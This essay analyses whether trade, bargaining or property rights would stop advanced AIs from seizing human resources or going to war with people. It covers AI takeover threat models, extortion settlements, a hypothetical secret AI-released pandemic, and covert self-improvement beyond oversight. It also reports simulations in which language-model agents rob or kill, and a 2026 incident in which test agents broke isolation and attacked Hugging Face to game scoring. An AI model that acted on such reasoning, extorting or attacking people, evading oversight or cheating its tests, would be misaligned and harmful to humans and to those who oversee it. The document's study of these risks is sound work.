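An AI might buy people's resources instead of seizing them. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could give it a reason to keep the peace, but "only until the resources were reallocated". Once the AI had bought what it wanted, it would lose nothing by attacking the sellers unless they had something else to offer. Salib and Goldstein say people will remain safe in the long run only if AIs continue to value human labour.

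On this argument, trade could remain worth more to AIs than seizure for a long time, even if AIs become better than people at everything. An AI might be so good at the task it values most that it would rather pay people to maintain its computers than use its own scarce capacity. This depends on people not using up the resource the AI is shortest of.

Filan raised two problems with this argument. First, people could have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to live on. Second, an AI might find people too difficult to instruct. Even sweeping around its computers might involve so many rules about which parts to touch, and with which brush, that the AI would rather do the job itself. Salib accepted that either could happen. He said wages could fall almost to zero "and everybody dies" if there were far more human workers than the AIs needed.

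Smaller gains from trade would also make peace more fragile. If human work were worth 0.3 per round to the AI instead of 3, trade would need 16,667 rounds to pass 5,000, and would never pass it if the AI discounted future gains by more than 0.006% per round.

Salib said his proposal can work without certainty that human labour will stay valuable, as long as it is not obvious that its value will run out. Filan asked whether people should then avoid looking into the question. Salib replied that both sides have to believe trade might continue indefinitely, and that one option would be not to investigate and hope the AIs did not work out the answer either. On balance, he thought it was probably better to know more, because people could then use law to steer towards outcomes in which trade continues.

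This is an uncomfortable basis for peace because an AI capable enough to threaten humanity could probably estimate what human labour was worth to it, and might do so before people did.

Guive Assadi, who also supports property rights for AIs, says in episode 48 (2026) of the same podcast that his proposal differs from Salib and Goldstein's on this point. He says they envision AIs that still want to employ people for work such as maintaining data centres.

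### AIs that become too powerful

Salib and Goldstein do not claim that trade would restrain an AI that could easily defeat humanity and had no use for people. If the first AIs that people consider for rights are already this powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." They argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach this point, because it would have to win quickly and with few losses, before people could destroy the resources it wanted.

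But rights could help a weaker AI become strong enough to attack. It could use its earnings to buy computing power, weapons or political influence, and attack once it no longer needed to trade. The paper replies that without rights there would be a war anyway, so at worst rights would delay it. It acknowledges that the delay could do serious harm, because people might have had some chance against the original AI and none against the more powerful one.

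To reduce this danger, they would give AIs duties as well as rights. The law could forbid AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight, or from getting better at certain tasks that people still do best. AIs would have to disclose information to regulators and would face heavy penalties for breaking the rules.

An AI with property and customers has something to lose, so fines could deter it, whereas they could not deter an AI that expects to be deleted. But they would work only while the AI valued its place in the economy more than what it could gain by attacking. The duties might help preserve that preference but could not create it. Enforcing them would also require people to detect secret improvements in systems at least as capable as themselves.

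### Whether economic rights are enough

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, suggest that economic rights may not be enough when survival is at stake. They point out that governments can dissolve corporations at their discretion, so an AI with only a corporation's rights could own property and win lawsuits but still be destroyed. In such conflicts, they argue, cooperation may be reliable only if AIs have rights that no state may revoke, as people do. They do not propose such rights for current AI systems.

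Their article mainly addresses a different objection. Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark have warned that giving AIs rights could prevent people from switching off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon reply that, under US law, even an AI with a right to continued existence could be subject to a compulsory off-switch, as long as switching it off did not destroy it. The authorities would save the AI's state so they could restart it later, and they would have to follow fair procedures, as they do when they quarantine a person or detain a suspect before trial.

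In Salib and Goldstein's first game, an AI that people attack without warning gets nothing. An AI that instead expected suspension and a fair review might find people less threatening, so it would have less reason to strike first out of fear. But it would still have reason to attack people for their land and energy, which would be worth just as much to it.

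## The case that bargaining is cheaper than fighting

An AI that wanted people's land and energy could demand a share of them instead of fighting. War would destroy some of what the two sides were fighting over, so both could end up with more if they agreed on a division beforehand. This argument does not rely on comparative advantage, and it would apply even if people had nothing to sell.

Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, has made this case in online posts and discussions. He argues that an attempt to take over the world might fail, or be discovered before it began, especially if it needed many allies. An AI with exceptional abilities could instead earn exceptional wages and buy what it wanted. Barnett thinks the AI would lose nothing by its own standards, but this overlooks what it would have to pay. If AI as significant as the Industrial Revolution arrives this century, he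 puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5%, though he considers a settlement more likely.

### What each side would accept

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon set out the best-known version of the argument, the bargaining model of war. In this model, two sides dispute a stock of resources, and if they fight, the winner takes whatever the war leaves intact.

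In an example that Salib and Goldstein adapt from the economist Christopher Blattman, a war between people and AIs would destroy 20% of the resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each would therefore expect 40% from fighting, which is half of the remaining 80%. Both would do better under any division that gave each of them more than 40%, so the bargaining range consists of the divisions in which the AIs get between 40% and 60%.

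More generally, let p be the AI's chance of winning and w the share of resources that war would destroy. The AI expects p(1 − w) from war, and people expect (1 − p)(1 − w). Under a peaceful deal, the AI's share therefore has to lie between

p(1 − w) and p(1 − w) + w

The range of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to war is as wide as the share that war would destroy. If war would destroy anything, and the two sides agree on each side's odds of winning, some peaceful division is better for both.

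That division may still leave people with very little. Suppose the AI would win 99% of the time and war would destroy only 1% of the resources. The AI would expect about 98% from war and accept no less in a bargain, so people would keep between 1% and 2%.

| AI's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | Least the AI would accept | What people could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% to 60% |
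| 75% | 20% | 60% | 20% to 40% |
| 90% | 10% | 81% | 9% to 19% |
| 99% | 20% | 79.2% | 0.8% to 20.8% |
| 99% | 1% | 98.0% | 1.0% to 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% to 0.2% |

People can therefore avoid war and still lose much of their property. They now own almost everything an AI might want. If an AI held 10% of all resources and had an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the total, people would have to hand over at least another 30% of the total to keep the peace. If the same AI had a 99% chance of winning and war would destroy 1%, they would have to hand over at least 88%. They could keep everything they own only if the AI already held as much as it could expect to get by fighting.

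The seizure test compared attacking people with leaving their property alone. In the bargaining model, an AI can also threaten to attack and win concessions without fighting. One critic told Barnett that such a settlement amounts to extortion. The critic expected the terms to get worse as war became less risky for AIs, until the AIs offered people a painless death in return for not resisting. Even that deal would count as a gain for both sides compared with war.

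The model does not determine where in the range the two sides would settle. An AI that could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer would leave people with the bottom of that range. It might be able to push them lower still, because the model includes only resources, and people who expected to die if they lost a war might accept less than their average winnings from fighting.

### What a small share would be worth

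Barnett has suggested that people could still be well off with a very small share. Whether that is true depends on what the two sides are dividing. One percent of the Sun's output would be about 22 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, but 1% of Earth's land would not be enough if land were all they were dividing. Housing everyone at Bangladesh's population density would take about 4% of it, and farms now use about a third.

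A larger prize also makes the losses from war less important. A war on Earth would destroy almost none of the Sun's output, so people's share would depend almost entirely on their chance of winning. If that chance were one in a million, they could hold out for a millionth of the Sun's output, which is still about 2,200 times what Earth receives.

However, an AI trying to expand into space might want Earth's resources first, to avoid an early delay. People would then be asking for the resources the AI was least willing to give up, and a promise of sunlight elsewhere would help them little in the meantime.

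People could try to improve their terms by making war more destructive. Salib and Goldstein mention armies that burned their own crops as they retreated. They also suggest a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources AIs valued if the AIs took over. It is named after a Soviet system for launching nuclear weapons even if the country's leaders were dead. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning but war would destroy 30% of the resources, people could keep up to about 31% in a peaceful deal.

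The AI would have to believe that the system worked and that it could not disable the system first. An AI that could win with few losses, before people had time to ruin anything, would have almost no reason to bargain.

### When the two sides disagree about the odds

If some peaceful division is always better for both sides, it is puzzling that wars happen. Fearon's two main explanations are that each side may have private information about its own strength and that one side may be unable to trust the other to keep a deal. The online essay *The Puzzle of War* adds irrational leaders and unreasonable preferences. Barnett's list includes prizes that the two sides cannot divide, but he sees no good reason to expect any of the problems on his list to arise between people and AIs.

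In an online exchange with Barnett, the computer engineer Wei Dai imagined an AI that thinks it has a 99% chance of winning a war while people think they have a 50% chance. If war would destroy 20% of the resources, the AI would demand at least 79% and people would demand at least 40%, which adds up to more than 100%. They could reach a deal only if they expected war to destroy at least about a third of the resources.

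An AI and humans could try to settle who would win a fight by sharing what they know. But each side has a reason to bluff, because the side that seems stronger can get better terms. Revealing a real strength can also make it less useful. If an AI explained how it would defeat people, they could prepare a defence.

Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that people and AIs would be especially likely to disagree about their odds of winning a war. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's test scores into those odds. People and AIs have never fought a war, and much of the fighting might take place on computer networks. Developers cannot fully explain how their systems reach decisions, and a system may behave differently outside the tests. People and AIs might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People who regard AIs as tools might not believe they could lose to them,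 and so might see nothing to bargain over.

Barnett replied to Dai that people are already irrational, yet most are not living in a war zone at any given time. He saw no reason why war should become more likely if one side became more rational. Dai answered that people can judge their chances against each other from past wars, but would have no such record against AIs. This seems right for a first conflict, because an AI can be rational without knowing what weapons people have, and without people knowing what it can do.

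Some attacks also depend on secrecy, which rules out bargaining. The critic who described settlements as extortion imagined an AI that expects to double its wealth if a pandemic kills the people who are mismanaging their side of a contract. The AI would have a 40% chance of getting caught if it released the disease secretly. People would gladly pay it not to release the disease, but it cannot ask for the money without revealing the plan. If they did pay, the same AI or another one could return with a larger demand.

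### When one side is getting stronger

A deal can also fail when both sides know the odds. In a commitment problem, a deal would benefit both sides, but one of them would later gain by breaking it, so the other will not agree to it now. A shift in power can create this problem.

Suppose people and an AI divide the world's output each year for two years. If they fight in the first year, war destroys 20% of both years' output and the winner takes the rest. People have an 80% chance of winning in the first year but only a 5% chance in the second.

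If people fight now, they can expect 80% of the remaining 1.6 years' output, or 1.28 years' worth. If they wait, the AI will be able to demand at least 76% of the second year's output, leaving them at most 24%. Even if the AI lets them have everything in the first year, they will get at most 1.24 years' worth in total, so they do better to fight now.

Both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 75% of the output each year. People would get 1.5 years' worth of output instead of 1.28, and the AI would get 0.5 instead of 0.32. But nothing would stop the AI from demanding 76% in the second year instead of the 25% it had promised to accept.

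Political scientists call this the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. Goldstein also cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and scholars who think Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger.

Goldstein expects AIs to gain power because models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, some abilities may appear suddenly, and AIs can help build better AIs. The suddenness matters because, according to later work by Fearon, rational parties may be able to keep adjusting their deal if power shifts gradually. They would have no chance to do so if it shifted suddenly.

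Some bargains would themselves shift power. In the 1967 Six-Day War, whichever side held the Golan Heights would gain a military advantage, so dividing the territory could not have settled the dispute. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in bargaining between people and AIs. An AI might want the right to improve itself, and even a limited right would make it somewhat stronger in the next negotiation. People might want an off-switch, which would leave the AI much weaker. An AI could also use land or computing power it received in one settlement to get better terms in the next.

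### Limiting a war and preventing one

The third danger in Goldstein's paper is that people and AIs might be unable to limit a war once it began. Human enemies often limit their wars by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Each side spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. AIs might have no cities or civilians to protect, and their data centres might be inside human cities.

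In the paper's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore expects to do better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

This is mainly a reason to expect a war to be worse, though Goldstein lists it as a cause of war. If both sides knew that fighting would destroy more, the bargaining range would widen and they would have more reason to settle.

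The paper proposes a remedy for each danger:

- To help the two sides agree on the odds, developers could measure AI abilities better, learn more about how their systems work, and build AIs that reason more like people.
- To prevent sudden shifts in power, governments could limit how quickly AIs improve and stop them from improving other AIs.
- To create boundaries that both sides recognise, people could give AIs a territory such as Antarctica, or publish a list matching each human city with a cluster of computers that they would destroy in return.

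Goldstein also suggests giving AIs property rights and a place in democratic politics, since trading partners seem less likely to fight each other, as do democracies.

These measures are meant to prevent or limit war, but not all of them would protect people's property. With better measurement, both sides might learn that the AI had a 99% chance of winning. They could then agree on a peaceful division, but people would keep very little if war would destroy little. A cap on AI abilities seems more useful because it could both prevent war and preserve people's bargaining power. Giving AIs territory might weaken that bargaining power if they used the territory to become stronger.

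Goldstein applies the model only to AIs with roughly human-level power. People do not bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill, and a much stronger AI would similarly lose little by fighting humans. A commenter on the forum introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* doubted that "human level" covers a wide range of abilities. If AIs pass through that range quickly, the model may apply only briefly.

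Another commenter doubted, as Barnett does, that a war would put all people on one side and all AIs on the other. Goldstein replied to the commenter that the argument requires only one AI, or a group acting together, with enough power to compete with states.

### Trading now and seizing later

An AI that expected to grow stronger could trade peacefully now and take people's property later. Dai asked how people would know that an AI faction that agreed to peace would not do this. Dai expected that, without a believable assurance, people would lose their property fairly soon, either all at once or gradually through theft, scams and blackmail. Dai compared these people to landlords after communist takeovers, who consumed much more than they produced and whom society had little reason to protect.

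This could happen without a war. In the two-year example, people strike first because they are still stronger. If the AI is already stronger, people may have no better choice than to accept worse terms each time it returns to bargain. As an AI's chance of winning rises from 50% to 99%, and the share that war would destroy falls from 20% to 1%, the most people can keep falls from 60% to 2%.

Barnett replies that people would become less important to AIs as they became easier to harm. Few people today have any reason to attack hunter-gatherers, who control very little and rarely get in anyone's way. Other people might have a reason if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments. This is a good reply to the fear that AIs would attack people to remove an obstacle. It does not explain why AIs would leave people with valuable land or energy, which matters because Barnett hopes people will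 remain wealthy owners. He also expects AIs to defend property rules for their own protection, but that is a separate argument.

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade can overcome the Thucydides Trap because it creates new wealth, whereas the trap arises when each side can gain only at the other's expense. Trade could tip a close decision. In the two-year example, people would do better to wait if trade gave them more than an extra 4% of a year's output. But trade of that value would only remove their reason to strike first. The AI could still demand 76% of the output in the second year, less whatever trade with people was worth to it.

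DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be able to commit themselves in ways humans can't, and could use these commitments when bargaining with each other. This would protect people only if they could check that an AI had really bound itself, and Dai doubted that they could rule out a trick. People might do better to insist on something they could use against an AI that broke its word, such as a dead hand system, but it would have to keep working as the AI became more capable.

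More modestly, Barnett also thinks that even if AIs extorted wealth from people, AIs would create so much new wealth that people would end up no worse off than if AIs had never existed. If people now own everything and end up with 2%, they would be as rich as before if total wealth grew 50-fold, and richer if it grew more.

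## The case that secure property protects people with nothing left to sell

Matthew Barnett expects AIs to defend property rules for their own protection. Guive Assadi, his colleague at Mechanize, develops this idea in the blog post *The case for AI property rights* (last edited January 2026). Assadi argues that AIs able to own property would come to depend on the rules that protect it, and that robbing people would weaken those rules. People could therefore remain safe as owners even after their labour became worthless.

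The AIs in this proposal have goals that persist across situations. They could refuse work, earn wages, make contracts and own land, shares or bonds. People would no longer own AIs, but they would still own land and companies, including those that build AIs, and could live on the income.

### Why other states leave Alaska alone

Alaska's property, excluding what the federal government owns, is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would win a war if Alaska resisted. Assadi accepts that Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the main reason they don't take Alaskans' property is that everyone else would realise they could be next and fear for their own. Americans would also find less to buy, since few people would work hard on a restaurant that somebody might take from them.

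Assadi uses War Communism to show what happens when property becomes insecure. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and suppressed private trade. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their population.

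Expropriation can't account for all of this, because Russia was also fighting a civil war after years of world war. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who ran the factories and grew the grain, whereas AIs that robbed idle owners would lose output only if the robbery frightened other AIs into working or investing less.

Assadi calls secure property a focal point, meaning an arrangement that people follow because they expect others to. AIs would not need to like people or share their values to respect it. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest and buy paperclips. Hunter-gatherers often had to share what they killed, which suggests to Assadi that strong property rights come from the needs of large societies rather than human instinct.

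Assadi imagines AIs reasoning like the German pastor Martin Niemöller, whose poem begins with the authorities coming for other people. Niemöller is an awkward example because he supported Hitler at first and, by Assadi's account, turned against the regime only when it reached members of his own congregation. AIs that took as long to see the danger would do nothing to stop the first robbery.

### Owners instead of workers

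Salib and Goldstein's proposal protects people only while AIs want to buy their labour. In Assadi's argument, AIs would leave people's property alone to protect their own, even if they bought nothing from people.

Salib and Goldstein take as given how closely AIs share human goals, whereas Assadi thinks property rights would give companies a reason to improve this alignment. If an AI could keep its wages, a company could recover its training costs only by building an AI that wanted to repay them. A company that owns its AIs has less reason to worry about a revolt, because most of the harm would fall on others.

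Filan objected that a company able to make an AI hand over its wages could presumably make it do whatever else people wanted, so property rights would add little. Assadi agreed that property rights would be pointless for human safety if companies could control AIs this way forever. But he expects the values of later AIs to drift from those of the first ones, and he wants property rules to already protect people by then.

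### What AIs would gain and risk

AIs' fear of being expropriated next protects people only if there are many separate AIs and none can defeat the rest alone. The AIs must also have no reliable way to treat people as a special case, and they must lose more from weaker property rights in general than they gain by taking what people own.

A simple calculation shows how large that damage would have to be. Suppose people own a share h of all wealth, and AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already owns. An AI with wealth w then has w/(1 − h). If the seizure creates a chance x that the AI will later lose everything, it still gains on average when

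(1 − x) · w/(1 − h) > w

which simplifies to x < h. If people own 2% of all wealth, a 2% chance of being next is enough to cancel the gain. If they own half, the chance has to reach 50%. A general fall in the value of property works in the same way, so a 5% fall would outweigh the spoils only if people owned less than 5%.

AIs' fear of being expropriated next therefore protects people best once people own little compared with AIs. Assadi expects this to happen peacefully, because AIs will earn more than people and invest their earnings. The danger of expropriation is greatest if AIs become able to win a fight while people still own most property. This is a reason to let AIs start accumulating property early, while they are too weak to seize it.

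The risk an AI would accept also depends on who would get the seized property. An AI that owned almost nothing but expected an equal share would have much to gain and little to lose, so it would accept a far higher risk than x < h suggests.

Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one AI quickly outgrows the rest of the economy, because that AI would not need anyone else to work, invest or keep the law. This could happen through a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster without needing more chips. Assadi puts the chance of such an explosion at 5–10%, partly because past progress relied on growing supplies of chips and data, which could not keep up with it. Mainly because of scenarios in which one AI outgrows the economy, he puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% even if governments follow his advice, and perhaps twice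 that if they don't.

Having many AIs brings a different risk. Filan suggested that each might have, say, a 0.5% chance of trying some kind of expropriation, and that one attempt could set off others because property rights are hard to restore once broken. If the AIs acted independently, the chance of at least one attempt would be 39% with 100 AIs and over 99% with 1,000. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but replied that AIs might police each other, since every owner would have an interest in stopping the first attempt.

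### Robbing only people

Filan's main objection was that AIs could distinguish between those who do useful work and those who do none. Alaskans are much like other Americans, so an attack on them would alarm people elsewhere. But an AI that still had a job might not see itself as similar to an idle human owner.

Assadi answered by describing three generations of AI, A, B and C, each better than the last. The A AIs may be useful today, but one day they will be obsolete owners, just like people. If they help establish that owners may lose their property once they are no longer useful, they put their own property at risk.

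This argument works only if AIs conclude that people lost their property because they were useless. If AIs instead conclude that people lost it because they were human, an AI becoming obsolete would have much less to fear. AIs could encourage the second conclusion by writing a law that applied only to biological humans.

Evidence from foreign investment suggests that owners' reactions depend on who the victim is. In *The Shield of Nationality* (2015), Wellhausen studied governments in developing countries that broke contracts with multinational firms. She argues that other firms are likely to move investment elsewhere or leave when the victim comes from their own country, because they tend to see a compatriot's broken contract as a warning of trouble for themselves. They are unlikely to respond in costly ways when the victim comes from another country.

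Wellhausen also argues that governments have more freedom to break contracts when their investors come from more countries. Assadi hopes that a variety of AIs would make a joint attack on people harder to organise, but variety might also let AIs rob one group without alarming the rest. But losing everything is much worse for a group than a broken contract, so it might alarm others more widely.

Economists have also modelled the fear of being next. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) analyses which groups can hold power when nobody can make binding promises. A group can do so only if it is strong enough to win and no smaller group within it could break away and rule in its place.

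Suppose people have 3 units of power and two AIs have 4 and 5, and any group with more than half the power can expel the rest. Together, the AIs could expel the people, but the stronger AI would then hold 5 of the remaining 9 units and could expel the weaker one. The weaker AI is therefore safer if the people stay. An earlier version of the theory, *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), notes that ruling groups of two are generally unstable in this way under majority rule, while groups of three or more can last.

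Now suppose people have only 0.1 units and three AIs have 3, 4 and 5. The AIs can expel people and safely stop there, because none of them holds more than half of the remaining 12 units, and if two of them expelled the third, the weaker of the pair would be next. In this example people are safe only when they have enough power to affect what happens among the AIs, whereas Assadi writes that the security of property does not depend on the balance of hard power. The example leaves out the loss of work and investment that Assadi emphasises, which could still outweigh what the AIs would gain by expelling people.

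Filan also imagined an economy in which AIs too advanced to ever become obsolete do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40% and people do none. Assadi replied that if the strongest AIs robbed people, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the freed computers, which human conquerors cannot do. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might destroy their own computers first. He added that an economy would probably always need small, cheap AIs for repetitive work, so the strongest AIs would have to replace any they killed.

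Like Barnett, Assadi doubts that a war would put all AIs on one side and all people on the other. But if AIs had no rights, they would share a grievance against people. Assadi gives the example of Haiti, where a slave revolt ended with an order in 1804 to kill the remaining French.

### Taking part of what people own

AIs might take some of people's property without taking all of it. When Filan asked about a war that cost people 10% of their wealth, Assadi said this would be much more likely if AIs had no property rights. He expects wars and revolutions to continue and some people to lose property in them, but he considers this very different from extinction.

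One of Assadi's own historical examples shows how large a partial loss could be. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to adopt modern farming, which Assadi estimates would have required perhaps 10% of their land. The United States would have acquired the rest through what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. He considers the plan economically rational, though not necessarily just. If he is right, a government could rationally take most of a group's land without destroying confidence in property elsewhere.

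AIs with enough political influence could also take people's property through taxation. Governments already tax property without making owners expect to lose everything. If a person lives on a 4% annual return and the government introduces a 4% annual wealth tax, that person has no income left and must sell assets to buy food, while an AI that earns 10% keeps 6%. Because the tax applies equally to everyone, a successful AI would have little reason to see it as the start of wider seizures.

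In reply, Assadi's reasoning about obsolescence suggests that AIs would vote against the tax if they expected to live on low returns themselves one day. How strongly they opposed it would depend on how soon they expected that day to come and how much they could gain from the tax before then.

### Sudden improvements in coordination

Assadi writes that AIs able to coordinate perfectly would not need property rights, because those rights exist to solve coordination problems. He doubts that AIs will coordinate perfectly, because they could still hide information from each other or break agreements. Even if they jointly built a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces a deal, one of them could secretly give it a weakness.

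Filan thought a large leap was more likely than this suggests. Language let people cooperate in ways that animals can't, and it would be a strange coincidence if there were nothing comparable left to discover. For example, AIs might simulate a potential partner accurately enough to know in advance whether it would cheat.

Assadi replied that the leap might never come, or that people might be able to upgrade themselves enough to take part. If only some AIs made the leap, the others would see what happened to people and fear the same treatment. Assadi also argued that a large gap in ability need not make property insecure. For example, Amazon uses legal structures and software that a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand, but it doesn't seize his property.

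But the ice-cream seller is also protected by police and courts that Amazon does not control, so the comparison is reassuring only if something similar would restrain the most capable AIs. Assadi says the two sides also have to start within the same property system. He accepts that near-total expropriation may have been rational where they did not and the gap in ability was enormous, as when the British settled Tasmania.

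### How people treat animals

The gap between AIs and people may eventually be more like the one between people and animals, whose land and bodies people use without payment. Assadi replied that people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer. If they could, he said, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes, an example he borrowed from the writer Katja Grace. People can understand property and trade, so AIs could include them in at least the simpler parts of their economy.

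Filan then raised the harder case of pigs, which seem to understand not wanting to be killed but which people kill anyway. By Assadi's reasoning, people should worry that killing pigs sets an example for how more capable AIs might treat humans.

Assadi gave two reasons why the cases differ. Animals don't follow a rule against killing, so people break no mutual arrangement by killing them. And most people have never considered that AIs might one day judge their behavior, whereas every AI will know that more capable AIs may succeed it. Assadi conceded that the argument might be a reason for him to become vegetarian again.

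People who work on AI risk are a rough test of the second reason, because they have thought about more capable AIs. Filan believes that they are more likely to be vegetarian than the general population, but that most are not. They may doubt that future AIs will care how people treated pigs. AIs might similarly doubt that their successors would care how their predecessors treated people.

### Simulations of agents that can rob

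Researchers have built small artificial societies in which AI agents can produce, trade or steal. *Artificial Leviathan* (Gordon Dai, Siqi Yang and colleagues, 2024) gave each of nine agents running on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, 10 units of land and 2 units of food. Every agent ate one unit of food a day and could farm, propose a trade, try to rob another agent or make a gift. A victim could fight back or submit permanently to the robber in the hope of protection from others.

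Across 85 runs, robbery made up 39% of the agents' actions until all of them had submitted, directly or through others, to a single ruler. It then fell to about 4%, while farming rose from 48% to 74% and trade proposals from 13% to 23%.

The prompts are a more likely cause of the early violence than hunger, since the researchers had instructed the agents to be self-interested and to want status. Hunger does not explain the violence because an agent farming its original land would grow, on average, five times the food it needed. The later peace was also unlike the one Assadi describes. Most robbery stopped, but property did not become secure, because subordinates had no right to refuse when their superior took food or land.

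A second simulation tested how agents behave when they may die. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) placed agents on a grid where they could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other source.

GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in half. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared energy in 83% of trials. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not change.

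The percentages are consistent with only six trials per model, so small differences between models mean little. Adding one sentence had a large effect, which also makes it hard to predict what the same models would do elsewhere. With no witnesses and only one possible victim, an attack carried no risk of encouraging others. The test shows that some models will kill for resources in a simulation when they are about to run out, but a wealthy AI deciding whether to rob people would be in a very different situation.

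A 2025 experiment comes closer to testing whether AIs would support rules that protect cooperation. *PAVE* (2026), a paper on rule-breaking in simulated societies, reports that agents in the experiment chose between a group that punished free-riders and a group that did not. Models trained to reason tended to choose the group without punishment and exploit it, while GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated. Better reasoning therefore did not lead these agents to support enforcement. But the experiment tested free-riding rather than theft, and the agents had no long-held property to protect.

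Results like these also depend on the rules researchers choose. In *Artificial Institutions* (2026), four artificial buyers and four artificial sellers traded under different market rules. When they bargained in pairs, they agreed on reasonable prices but missed many trades that would have benefited both sides. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that economic simulations are still small and tightly constrained, often with only two agents. Some of those agents learned to divide markets between them without being told to, and only strict enforcement curbed the collusion. So even competing AIs may find ways to cooperate at the expense of others.

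### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 involved far more agents and a real victim. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that it meant to isolate from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored so they could cheat. They knew the attack was outside their assigned task but joined because they thought it would help the group.

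This is evidence against assuming that AIs can't organise. Within days, hundreds of agents had divided up the work and agreed on rules for sharing tools, although they duplicated effort and sometimes came into conflict. But they all worked for one company, and one model did most of the work. AIs with different developers, owners and goals might find it harder to act together.

The attack did not test whether property makes AIs more cautious, because the agents owned nothing. Assadi could even cite the attack in support of his proposal, since agents with no wages or savings had little to lose by breaking the rules.

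Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This is more troubling for Assadi's argument, because the fear of being expropriated next restrains an AI only if it cares about keeping its own property. If copies of a model cared more about their shared goals than about their individual property, a thousand of them might act like a single owner, with no reason to fear one another.

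## How often the two comparisons are confused

Armstrong and Yudkowsky both warn against treating comparative advantage as a reason to feel safe, but neither names anyone who makes that mistake. Fourteen texts that apply trade or comparative advantage to life with advanced AI give some idea of who does. Nine argue that trade or property will help people, and five criticise such arguments. The texts include academic papers, forum posts and a few tweets. They differ in what they compare trade with, whether they defend secure ownership or assume it, and whether they are about jobs, prosperity or survival.

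Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of how often people confuse trade's advantage over autarky with an advantage over seizure. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) notes that economists have written little about existential risk from AI. These 14 texts can't give a rate for the whole debate because they are not a random sample and include very few of the social media posts and conversations where loose versions of the argument may be most common.

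### From comparative advantage straight to safety

Only one of the nine favourable texts argues directly from comparative advantage to human survival. *AI alignment through comparative advantage*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI that wants to generate as many prime numbers as possible. The AI could maintain its own chips and power plants, but that would take computing power away from generating primes, so it leaves this work to people and cures diseases or grows crops for them in return. The author concludes that AIs "will always be incentivized to avoid human extinction", as long as their goals have no end point and people keep a comparative advantage.

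The post compares trade only with an AI doing everything itself. It takes as a premise Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs property and contract rights, but leaves out their comparison of trade with attack.

A commenter supplied the missing comparison. On an island with just enough food for two people, both do best to cooperate. But if one of them is an alien that can split into two copies, then once it is more productive than the human, it would gain by killing the human and feeding a copy instead. Suppose the alien makes three units of goods a day. A copy would make three more, so the alien would do better to keep trading only if trade with the human were worth more than three units a day. Trade could be worth much less than that even if the human had a comparative advantage.

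The author replied that the alien would attack only if it were sure of winning without serious injury. This is a reasonable answer, but it relies on the danger of fighting rather than on comparative advantage. The author also accepted that a "highly" superintelligent system could probably wipe out humanity without much risk to itself.

In another, similar online discussion, one commenter wrote that a sufficiently clever AI should understand comparative advantage. Others answered that the principle explains why trading with people is better than ignoring them, but that an AI might be able to convert them into something more productive. The first commenter agreed that comparative advantage would not matter if an AI could do that.

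### Arguments about jobs

Three of the texts ask whether people will still find paid work. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith (2024) argued that people might still find it even if AI became better than them at everything. He was answering technologists who expect mass unemployment. He wrote that his post "operated under the assumption that humans own AI", and he listed the possibility that AIs would demand ownership for themselves as a separate worry.

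When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he complained that most readers had misunderstood him. The misreading he described was about how certain his claim was, not about safety. Readers thought he had promised everyone a good job, when he had said only that good jobs were possible under certain conditions.

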